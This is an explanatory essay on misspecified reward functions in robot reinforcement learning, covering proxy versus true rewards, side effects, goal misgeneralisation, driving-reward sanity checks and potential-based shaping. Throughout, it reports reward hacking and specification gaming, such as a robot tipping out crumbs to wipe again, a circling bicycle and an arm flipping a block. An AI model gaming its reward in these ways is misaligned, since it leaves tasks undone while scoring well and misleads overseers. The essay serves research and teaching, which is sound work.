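# Unknown and misspecified reward functions in robot learning, and why the errors surface only in use

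## What a reward function is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, such as a robot, by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives a number to each step of the robot's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot towards behaviour with a higher total. Because the reward function defines the task, a mistake in it tends to become a mistake in what the robot does.

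To train a robot arm to wipe a kitchen table with a sponge, an engineer might award points for each spot of dirt removed, subtract a little for each second that passes, and subtract more for each second in which the arm presses too hard. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) describes a similar reward for simulated table-wiping, with terms for dirt wiped, distance to the dirt and contact with the table, penalties for excessive force and fast movement, and a final reward for a clean table. Neither wiping reward includes a term for a glass standing on the table. For opening a drawer, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combines a bonus for bringing the gripper towards the handle, twice the fraction by which the drawer is open, and 5 points once the drawer passes a threshold such as 90% of its range. *HANDFUL* (2026), in which a robot hand pulls a drawer while still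 holding an object, uses seven weighted terms, including a penalty for collisions.

### States, actions, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the arm, the sponge, the dirt and everything else on the table are), a set of actions (the commands the arm can carry out), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption makes it safe to choose an action from the current state alone.

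A robot's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Each execution of the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. The same policy can produce different trajectories from one run to the next, so the goal of training is to maximize the expected return.

Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Roy gives the rule of thumb that about 1/(1−γ) steps then count towards the return, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. For an arm that carries out twenty commands a second, that is five seconds, so damage that shows up a minute later has almost no effect on the return.

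### A linear reward in numbers

Much of the research on wrong rewards assumes one simple form. The engineer picks some features, which are measured properties of behaviour, and gives each a weight. Write φ for the list of feature values and w for the list of weights. The reward is then

r = w·φ,

each feature times its weight, added up. Because the features accumulate along a trajectory, the return is w·φ as well, with φ now standing for the totals. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this form, and so do Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, whose simulated arm carries a cup of coffee and whose features include the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays.

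Suppose the three features for the kitchen table are spots of dirt removed, seconds taken and seconds of pressing too hard, with weights of 5, −0.1 and −2. The total rewards for four possible runs, without discounting, are as follows.

| Run | Spots removed | Seconds | Seconds pressing too hard | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful wipe | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 − 6 − 0 = 94 |
| Hasty wipe that sweeps a glass to the floor | 20 | 40 | 0 | 100 − 4 − 0 = 96 |
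| Heavy-handed wipe | 20 | 40 | 5 | 100 − 4 − 10 = 86 |
| Wipe, tip out more crumbs, wipe again | 40 | 100 | 0 | 200 − 10 − 0 = 190 |

The weights work as exchange rates. One spot is worth 50 seconds, so scrubbing out a stubborn stain increases the reward only if it takes less than 50 seconds. One second of pressing too hard reduces the reward as much as 20 seconds of delay. An engineer who chooses these weights commits to these rates, even if they were only thinking that dirt matters a lot and speed matters a little.

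A feature can be any function of the state, so the form is more flexible than it looks. The published wiping reward, for instance, passes the distance to the dirt through a curve that flattens out when the sponge is far away.

### True, proxy and unknown rewards

Anyone who lives in the house would prefer the careful wipe to the one that breaks a glass. The true reward is the one that would score behaviour as the people concerned would. If the true reward has a fourth feature, the number of glasses broken, with a weight of −50, the hasty run's score falls from 96 to 46 and the careful run's stays at 94. The proxy reward is the one used in training, here the engineer's three terms.

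No one writes down the true reward in full. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes it to be too complex to codify exactly and treats it as unknown to the machine. The true reward also depends on whose interests count. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that scoring a drive well means weighing the interests of passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and that the right weights vary by region and even by context for the same car. A robot working at a kitchen table has fewer stakeholders, but they may still include an owner, a landlord and a child who left a drawing there.

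A proxy reward is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from the true reward. A difference in numbers alone does no harm. For example, doubling every weight doubles every return but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each truly worth 1. A proxy that gives a point for the attic and nothing for the others ranks the attic alone (1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (0), although their true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom never reverses a true ranking, but it ties some options whose true values differ and gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen.

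Coarse weights can cause a reversal even when the proxy includes every room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 points against 1), even though their true values are 2.5 and 3.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has the higher expected return under the first reward and π has the higher expected return under the second. They prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they order all policies identically or one of them is constant. This result is severe partly because the definition is strict. A single reversal anywhere among the possible policies makes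 two rewards hackable, whether or not training would ever lead there.

A reward function can also be unknown, in which case the robot must infer one from people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether distance to the laptop is unimportant or the person had too much to attend to. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot has the features but not the weights. The inferred reward serves as the robot's proxy reward, and it can be misspecified just as a handwritten one can. Researchers call the inferred reward a reward model when it is a function fitted to data, usually a neural network.

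### Four kinds of error

The broken glass is an omitted attribute, something people care about that the reward does not measure. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the others. In the linear form, the glass has a weight of zero, so breaking it is worthwhile for any gain, even one second saved.

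Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three kinds of error in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, with examples from road traffic. Misweighting occurs when the proxy reward covers the right concerns but gets their relative importance wrong, as when a traffic controller's reward gives too little weight to acceleration, and with it carbon emissions. In the kitchen-table example, if the engineer had entered −0.2 for pressing too hard instead of the correct −2, the heavy-handed run would score 95 instead of 86 and beat the careful one. Saving just two seconds would then be enough to offset the penalty for one second of hard pressing.

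Their second category, ontological errors, covers rewards that measure the right goal in the wrong way. A city that wants less congestion can measure average vehicle speed or average commute length, and the two can give different results. The engineer who wants a clean table might likewise score the area the sponge has passed over, since that is easier to compute than the amount of dirt. A robot that smeared syrup across the whole table would then score well, even though the table was still dirty.

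A reward function has an error of scope when it measures the right thing over too small a domain. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. If the reward for wiping a table counts only the dirt on the tabletop, a robot can increase its reward by pushing the crumbs onto the floor.

These categories overlap. Omitting a term is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, and Pan and colleagues, who have no separate category for omissions, classify a pandemic-policy reward that leaves out political cost as "ontological". The distinction is still useful in practice because an engineer can fix a wrong weight by changing a number, while fixing an omission requires someone to think of the glass and then give the robot some way to detect one.

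A reward can also contain terms that do not belong in it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help achieve it. They give a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to very poor results under the true reward. Contact between sponge and table, for instance, is a means to a clean table. If the reward gives contact enough weight, a robot could score well by resting the sponge on a clean patch. Engineers often add such terms on purpose, as reward shaping, to speed up learning.

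### Negative side effects and reward hacking

A negative side effect is harm done because the reward didn't account for the thing harmed. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. An engineer who thinks of the vase can solve the problem by adding a penalty for breaking it, but a room contains many breakable things, and listing them all may not be feasible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. That paper uses the term more broadly, for any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, so it includes harm that is unavoidable or that comes from a robot's incomplete knowledge.

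Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward and poorly on the true reward. In the last run in the table, for example, the robot tips out fresh crumbs and wipes them up. This earns 190 points, about twice the return of the careful wipe, but leaves the tabletop no cleaner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an older textbook example, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. The engineer could score the dirt that remains in view instead of the dirt removed, but the robot might then close its eyes, as Amodei and colleagues remark of their own cleaning robot.

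Competent engineers usually choose a measure like that because it works well on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. A cleaner who uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but a robot trained to maximise bleach consumption can break that correlation by pouring bleach down the drain.

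Taken literally, the definition of reward hacking also covers the broken glass, which scored 96 on the proxy and 46 on the true reward. Writers mostly reserve the term for cases where the task is left undone, and they call it a side effect when the robot cleans the table but damages something else. Knox and colleagues object to the word "hacking" because they consider it unfair to blame the machine for correctly optimising a flawed reward. Their objection is fair, though the term is now established.

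### Faults that resemble a wrong reward

Bad behaviour does not by itself prove that the reward is wrong. To check, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and the altered version. If the original has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault, as it is with the broken glass. If the altered version has the higher return, the cause may be something else.

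The fault may lie in the training. Suppose the robot spends 60 seconds and removes only 10 of the 20 spots, for a return of 44. The reward already scores the careful wipe far higher, but the learning algorithm failed to find it. More training or a better algorithm could help, and a new reward might not. Published work often makes this hard to judge. Among eight papers on autonomous driving whose rewards included shaping terms, Knox and colleagues found only three that reported the return of the learned policies, so readers of the other five could not easily tell a weak optimiser from a bad reward. Poor optimisation can also hide a wrong reward, since a weak algorithm may never find the trick with the crumbs. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited flaws that less capable ones did not.

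Perception can also cause the failure. Suppose the reward includes the full penalty of 50 for a broken glass, but the camera fails to pick out clear glass against a pale table. The robot hits the glass and correctly receives a low return. In simulation, an engineer can test for this by giving the policy the true positions of objects and seeing whether the fault disappears. Perception errors and reward errors are harder to separate when the reward itself depends on perception. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot whose reward relies on a classifier for grass and dirt paths. When the robot meets lava, the classifier's output is meaningless, and so is the reward computed from it. They reasonably count this as a misspecified reward, because the function the robot maximises differs from the one its designer intended.

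The case hardest to distinguish from a wrong reward function is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward function is right but the policy has learned a different goal. Suppose a robot earns points for each dirty cup it carries to the sink, and in training the dirty cups were always at the left end of the counter. A policy of carrying whatever is at the left end earns full points. In a home where somebody has left a phone there, the robot skilfully carries the phone to the sink, even though the reward function would give it no points for doing so.

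*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described this failure under an earlier name and stressed that it can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified. In its best-known example, a video game, the coin was always at the far right during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from ordinary breakdown by requiring that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting while its behaviour fits some other goal. A robot that freezes in front of an unfamiliar counter does not qualify. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

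The two failures need different remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training situations in which the best way to pursue the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Such situations provide no signal against the wrong goal, however good the reward is. The cup-carrying robot therefore needs training with cups at both ends of the counter and other objects among them. The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. If the cup reward also lacked a term for breakage, more varied training would teach the robot to find the cups but not to avoid breaking them.

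## What people leave out when they write a reward for an everyday task

People often leave breakage out of a reward because they are thinking about the task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips by gripping too hard. Anyone who asks for a bag of chips wants them whole, but hardly anyone would say so. An engineer writing the reward has to express that preference in numbers, along with everything else a sensible helper would take for granted.

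### Why ordinary tasks are hard to score

Driving is the best-documented case. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a driving reward may need to cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Official measures are much narrower. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure covers only distance and one kind of failure.

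Even an attribute that everyone agrees on can be hard to define. Suppose a reward measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Obeying the law is no easier to define, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. Comfort depends partly on what passengers believe, so a car that brakes late can frighten them even if it had plenty of room to stop.

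The designer also has to add the attributes together. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that rewards work best when every outcome has a value in one unit, such as money or time, and that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Knox and colleagues still suggest trying money for driving, where some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

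The right values also change with context. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that driving rewards often set a fixed target speed, usually based on the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather. None of the papers they reviewed adapted the reward to context.

Sometimes a change in the environment leaves no workable penalty. In an example adapted from Littman and colleagues, a robot can reach its goal by two routes. On the first, it always bumps a table once. On the second, it usually touches nothing, but with probability p it gets stuck against a wall forever. The designer wants the best chance of arriving without a bump, so the second route is always the right choice. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, each step in contact with something subtracts r points, and the discount factor is 0.8, so being stuck forever carries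 the same penalty as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 bumps.

If p is 0.1, the expected number of bumps is 0.5 on the second route and 1 on the first, so any penalty above 0.16 per bump makes the second route the better choice. If p is 0.3, the second route has 1.5 expected bumps. Raising the penalty then favours the first route even more, so no penalty value produces the behaviour the designer wants. The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on whether the robot has already bumped something, and penalising only the first bump.

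Designers have no accepted way to show that one reward is better than another, and mostly train a policy and watch how it behaves. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward fits the interests of the people affected. The benefit of driving also comes mainly at the end of a trip, which tempts designers to add reward shaping along the way.

### Leaving something out means not caring about it

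Leaving comfort out of a driving reward gives it a weight of zero, however much the designer cares about it. Hard acceleration saves time, so if the reward favors speed, a rough trip scores higher than a smooth one. Some omitted attributes are protected by luck because the reward includes a related one, as when a penalty for collisions also protects the paintwork.

Nine of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed left out comfort, and the rewards consistently ignored fuel efficiency and cost. Many included collisions only as a fixed penalty, so a slow scrape was penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) also has no term for comfort. It adds up rewards for distance and speed, a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane, and a final bonus or penalty for how the trip ends.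 *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes poorly shaped rewards as a pervasive limitation of the field and argues that combining objectives into a single total hides the trade-offs between them.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so the reviewers had to write to the other nine papers' authors. The review applies eight "sanity checks", none of which requires training a robot. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

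| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Payments for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail offered a guarantee |
| Mismatched preferences | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 testable rewards failed |
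| Undesired risk tolerance | Gambles that score well but that people would refuse | All 9 testable rewards failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | No catastrophic cases; one racing car stuck to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but not to the reward | No count; passenger comfort is the example |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | No count; the example is a collision penalty alongside a charge for repairs |
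| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers examined in detail |

The second and third checks produced the most striking results, and both take only a little arithmetic.

### A crash or a parked car

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car.

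Suppose a reward gives a car 1 point for every 10 m of a 1 km trip and subtracts 20 points for a collision. A car that crashes at 500 m scores 50 − 20 = 30, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The reward therefore ranks crashing above staying parked, as it would with any penalty below 50.

Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison scored a crash above a parked car. One came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Knox and colleagues estimate that under this reward a crash scores 501, a parked car 0 and a successful 1 km trip 1003. They describe it as giving 1 point per metre and deducting 0.00002 points for total collision damage.

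The successful trip scores highest under all nine rewards, so a car that could always drive safely would have no reason to crash. The wrong ranking matters when the car cannot drive safely or when something blocks the road. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle that might score higher by ramming it than by waiting, because the penalties for delay keep adding up. By the review's estimates, one of the seven rewards subtracts about 10 points for each second at a standstill and 50 for a collision, so waiting five seconds is about as bad as crashing.

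One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, six of the other eight rewards still fail. The estimates rest on assumptions about speed and trip length and leave out discounting. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result.

### How much risk a reward accepts

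A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still tolerate far too many collisions. The third check finds the point at which a risky drive scores exactly as well as staying parked. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, that point is where

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash),

with G standing for the return. Raise the collision penalty in the example to 150. The crash now scores −100, the parked car 0 and the successful trip 100. Solving 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p) gives p = 0.5, or one successful trip for every crash. To express this as a distance, Knox and colleagues use

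km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip.

Here that gives (1 + 0.5) × 1 = 1.5 km. A car that crashed slightly less often than once every 1.5 km would score better by driving than by staying parked.

In this simple example, 1.5 km is also the distance over which the car earns 150 points, so a collision penalty requires only as much safe driving as it takes to earn the penalty back. The earlier fault also returns on longer trips. On a 4 km trip with the same penalty, a car that crashes halfway scores 200 − 150 = 50 points, more than the parked car.

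The two published rewards that had passed the second check came out at 1.02 km and 0.11 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, whose collision rate they estimated by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable. This implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. To set the same standard, the reward in the example would need a collision penalty of about 200,000 points, equal to the total from 2,000 successful trips. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but a gap this large leaves a lot of room for error.

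### Penalties that teach a robot not to move

One objection to a penalty of 200,000 is that a car could never learn to drive with it. Early in training the car crashes constantly, so it soon learns that parking scores best and stops practising. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this problem in an earlier driving method whose reward consisted only of a penalty for collisions, so that the best strategy was often to stay still. Another reward, which combined large safety penalties with terms for smoothness, led to comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

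Knox and colleagues reply that a car which won't move has correctly learned that it does not yet drive well enough. Whether a given collision penalty keeps it parked depends on how well it currently drives, but the definition of good driving should not change each time the car improves. They propose either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

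An experiment with simulated robot arms supports the first proposal. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained the arms to press a button and then sharply increased the penalty for collisions. With a standard method, the arms avoided the button and earned returns near zero. The paper's own method first searches for whole movements that score well and uses them to start the training. Its returns also fell under the higher penalty, but all of its policies still pressed the button. This was only one task, and it is weak evidence about how to find a good starting policy for city traffic.

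Some researchers avoid setting a single trade-off between safety and progress. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which responds to the failures that Knox and colleagues identified, arranges the driving objectives in a hierarchy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also favours ordered objectives, and criticises rewards written by language models for still combining everything into one number. But a strict ranking with safety at the top can also keep the car parked, since every trip carries some risk. One ranked scheme that Abouelazm and colleagues discuss sets a threshold for each objective, which someone has to tune by hand.

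### When the designer has the wrong picture of the robot

Designers can also leave something out because they are mistaken about what the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, start from a user's expectations, for example that the robot will reach one place and stay out of another. A reward is good enough for the user if every policy they think it could produce meets those expectations in the world as they picture it. Mechergui and Sreedharan call such a reward misspecified if at least one optimal policy for the real robot breaks an expectation. Their definition does not require a true reward.

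In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a robot can press one of two switches. The left-hand switch leads to an unsafe state and the right-hand switch to a safe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. If the supervisor rewards the robot for pressing the left-hand switch, it ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right-hand switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake. They conclude that sometimes no single reward is correct both under the supervisor's beliefs and in reality.

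That example depends on rewarding the press itself. A reward for reaching the safe state would work however the switches were wired, which is a good reason to follow Knox and colleagues' advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." But the advice does not help with outcomes the designer believes are impossible. A designer who thinks a robot cannot climb onto the table will not write a penalty for standing on it.

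Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers from the written reward what the user expected the robot to do. It treats states that every optimal policy would visit, as the user understands the situation, as possible goals, and states that none would visit as possible dangers. If the real robot cannot reach all the possible goals while avoiding all the possible dangers, the algorithm asks the user about the states in conflict. In simulated grid worlds of up to 12 by 12 squares, it needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the type and size of grid.

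By design, the new algorithm's policies broke no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers the true reward from the written one without querying the user, broke between 0.9 and 6 on average. The comparison is a little unfair to inverse reward design because the simplified version skipped its main inference step. The new algorithm was also given the user's beliefs about the world, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate.

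*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that assumption by considering many possible pictures. It focuses on things people don't mention because they seem unavoidable. For example, a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may be looking forward to crossing the river and walking through the city centre. If the tourist doesn't know about the metro, every route they can imagine includes both, so they see no need to ask for them. A guide that knows about the metro might then plan a trip underground, and the tourist would miss both.

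One method lists the places that a user might consider unavoidable and looks for a plan that includes them all. It asks the user questions only when it cannot find such a plan. Users then only have to recognise a wish when asked about it, which is much more reasonable to expect of them than listing every wish in advance.

### Stating goals instead of writing rewards

Since rewards are easy to get wrong, people might do better by stating the goal instead. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with fifteen people who were not AI experts. The participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They tried to produce the behaviour in each video in two ways. They stated a goal by selecting the facts that should be true at the end, and wrote a reward by filling in a grid of points for taking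 particular actions when particular facts were true.

Only about 18% of the goals were correct, against 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the video ended with the suitcase on the floor. In a follow-up with five participants, the videos showed more clearly when facts stopped being true, and the share of correct answers rose to 73% for goals and 67% for rewards. In another version, fifteen people scored facts without reference to actions, and the share was 67% for both.

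Participants still preferred goals. In the first study, writing rewards took them about 80% longer than writing goals and felt like more work, and 87% found goals easier to specify. A separate group had to pick the behaviour that a given goal or reward would produce, and they were right more than 90% of the time with either.

Participants were also more likely to specify too much than too little, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. This doesn't show that omissions are rare, because the study could hardly have detected the kind that matters most in a home. Each task had only six or seven facts, all listed on the screen, and participants had just watched the behaviour they were supposed to describe, so nobody had to think of an unlisted fact such as the glass on the table.

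### Household preferences that people don't mention

Requests in a home are far less complete. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, point out that "prepare an apple" does not specify whether to wash or cut it or where to put it, and that people differ on all three. They built a test around 290 such preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. Some concern details, such as how full to fill a container, and others are rules about handling, storage or the order of steps. For each request, an AI model sees three examples of what the user has done before and must plan the task in a new setting.

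Their main measure is the number of edits needed to turn the model's plan into the one the user wanted. On handling and storage rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working from written records of the earlier examples, averaged 6.1 edits. The average fell to 2.4 when the model had to state the user's preference first, and to 0.1 when the researchers told it the preference, so nearly all of the difficulty with these rules was in working out what the user wanted. Preferences about order were harder. The average fell from 21.9 edits to 12.5 when the model stated the preference first, and was still 9.8 when it was told the preference, so planning was also a problem.

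The language models' plans addressed the literal request more than 95% of the time. A test that checked only whether the robot had prepared an apple would therefore have passed almost all of them, including many that ignored the user's habits.

Another approach is to interview the user beforehand. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model asks a limited number of questions about topics such as food, brands, company and time of day, then turns the answers into rules like "Always serve drinks cold, never hot". The model bases its questions on a sample of the tasks the robot will face, so a preference irrelevant to those tasks may never come up.

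## Tuning a reward by trial and error, by hand and with language models

The simplest reward for opening a drawer gives 1 point once the drawer is open and 0 at every other step. This reward is hard to exploit but also hard to learn from. Suppose opening the drawer takes ten correct movements in a row, and an untrained robot picks each one at random from four options. It succeeds about once in a million attempts (4^10 is roughly 1,050,000). All the other attempts score 0, whether the gripper nearly reached the handle or pointed at the ceiling, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring the attempts that came closer.

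The computer game NetHack poses the same problem. The player has to bring an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon back to the surface. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that a program can easily detect when this happens, but that it happens so rarely that a reward for it alone gives no usable signal. Researchers usually train on the game's score instead, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

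Designers of robot rewards may add points for bringing the gripper towards a handle. This practice, called reward shaping, can make a task learnable, but it can also change which behaviour scores highest.

### Points for going in circles

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions, with a goal just beyond the last one. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step along the row and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step along the row towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point by going forward and back again, and it can do this forever. Riding from the far end to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106 points, but only once, so a bicycle that makes 107 round trips without reaching the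 goal has a higher return.

Discounting can hide the mistake. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and riding to the goal about 103, so the best policy is still to ride to the goal. With γ = 0.999, which is also a common setting, the same shaping makes going back and forth worth about 501 points and riding to the goal only about 106, so the robot does better by never reaching the goal.

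Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who ran into this problem in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states closer to success. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

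F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this is the change in potential. The robot gains points for progress and loses the same number if it goes back. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, going from the first to the last adds 9 points and returning subtracts 9, so the total reward for a round trip is the same as it was before the designer added shaping.

| Move | No shaping | 3 points for each step forward | Potential rising by 3 |
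|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The same cancellation happens over any trajectory. With discounting, the extra rewards over T steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The terms for every state in the middle appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, so only the start and end terms remain. If the potential is zero where the task ends, or if the run is so long that γ^T is close to zero, the shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does in between. Policies that start from the same state all gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

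Klassen's slides give the full proof, which works one decision at a time. Write Q(s, a) for the highest expected return a robot can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best return from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the original reward, E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

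Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for non-optimal policies, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. It may leave the best policy unchanged in the task at hand, but the designer has no general guarantee that it will.

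The theorem does not specify which potential to use, but the ideal one would be the highest expected return available from each state. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the robot could recognise a good move at once. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train the robot, but a rough estimate can help. In one of Klassen's examples, a robot on a grid loses 1 point per step and gets about 0.8 squares closer to the goal each time, so a sensible potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

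Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, including the effects of any mistakes in that reward. If the original reward has no term for a broken glass, the best policy under the shaped reward is just as likely to break one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot in 2023 and found that it sped up learning only marginally. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which helps anyone who has to pick the weights by trial and error.

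### A flipped block and a circling boat

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up a block and placing it on another is difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over instead. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking it would.

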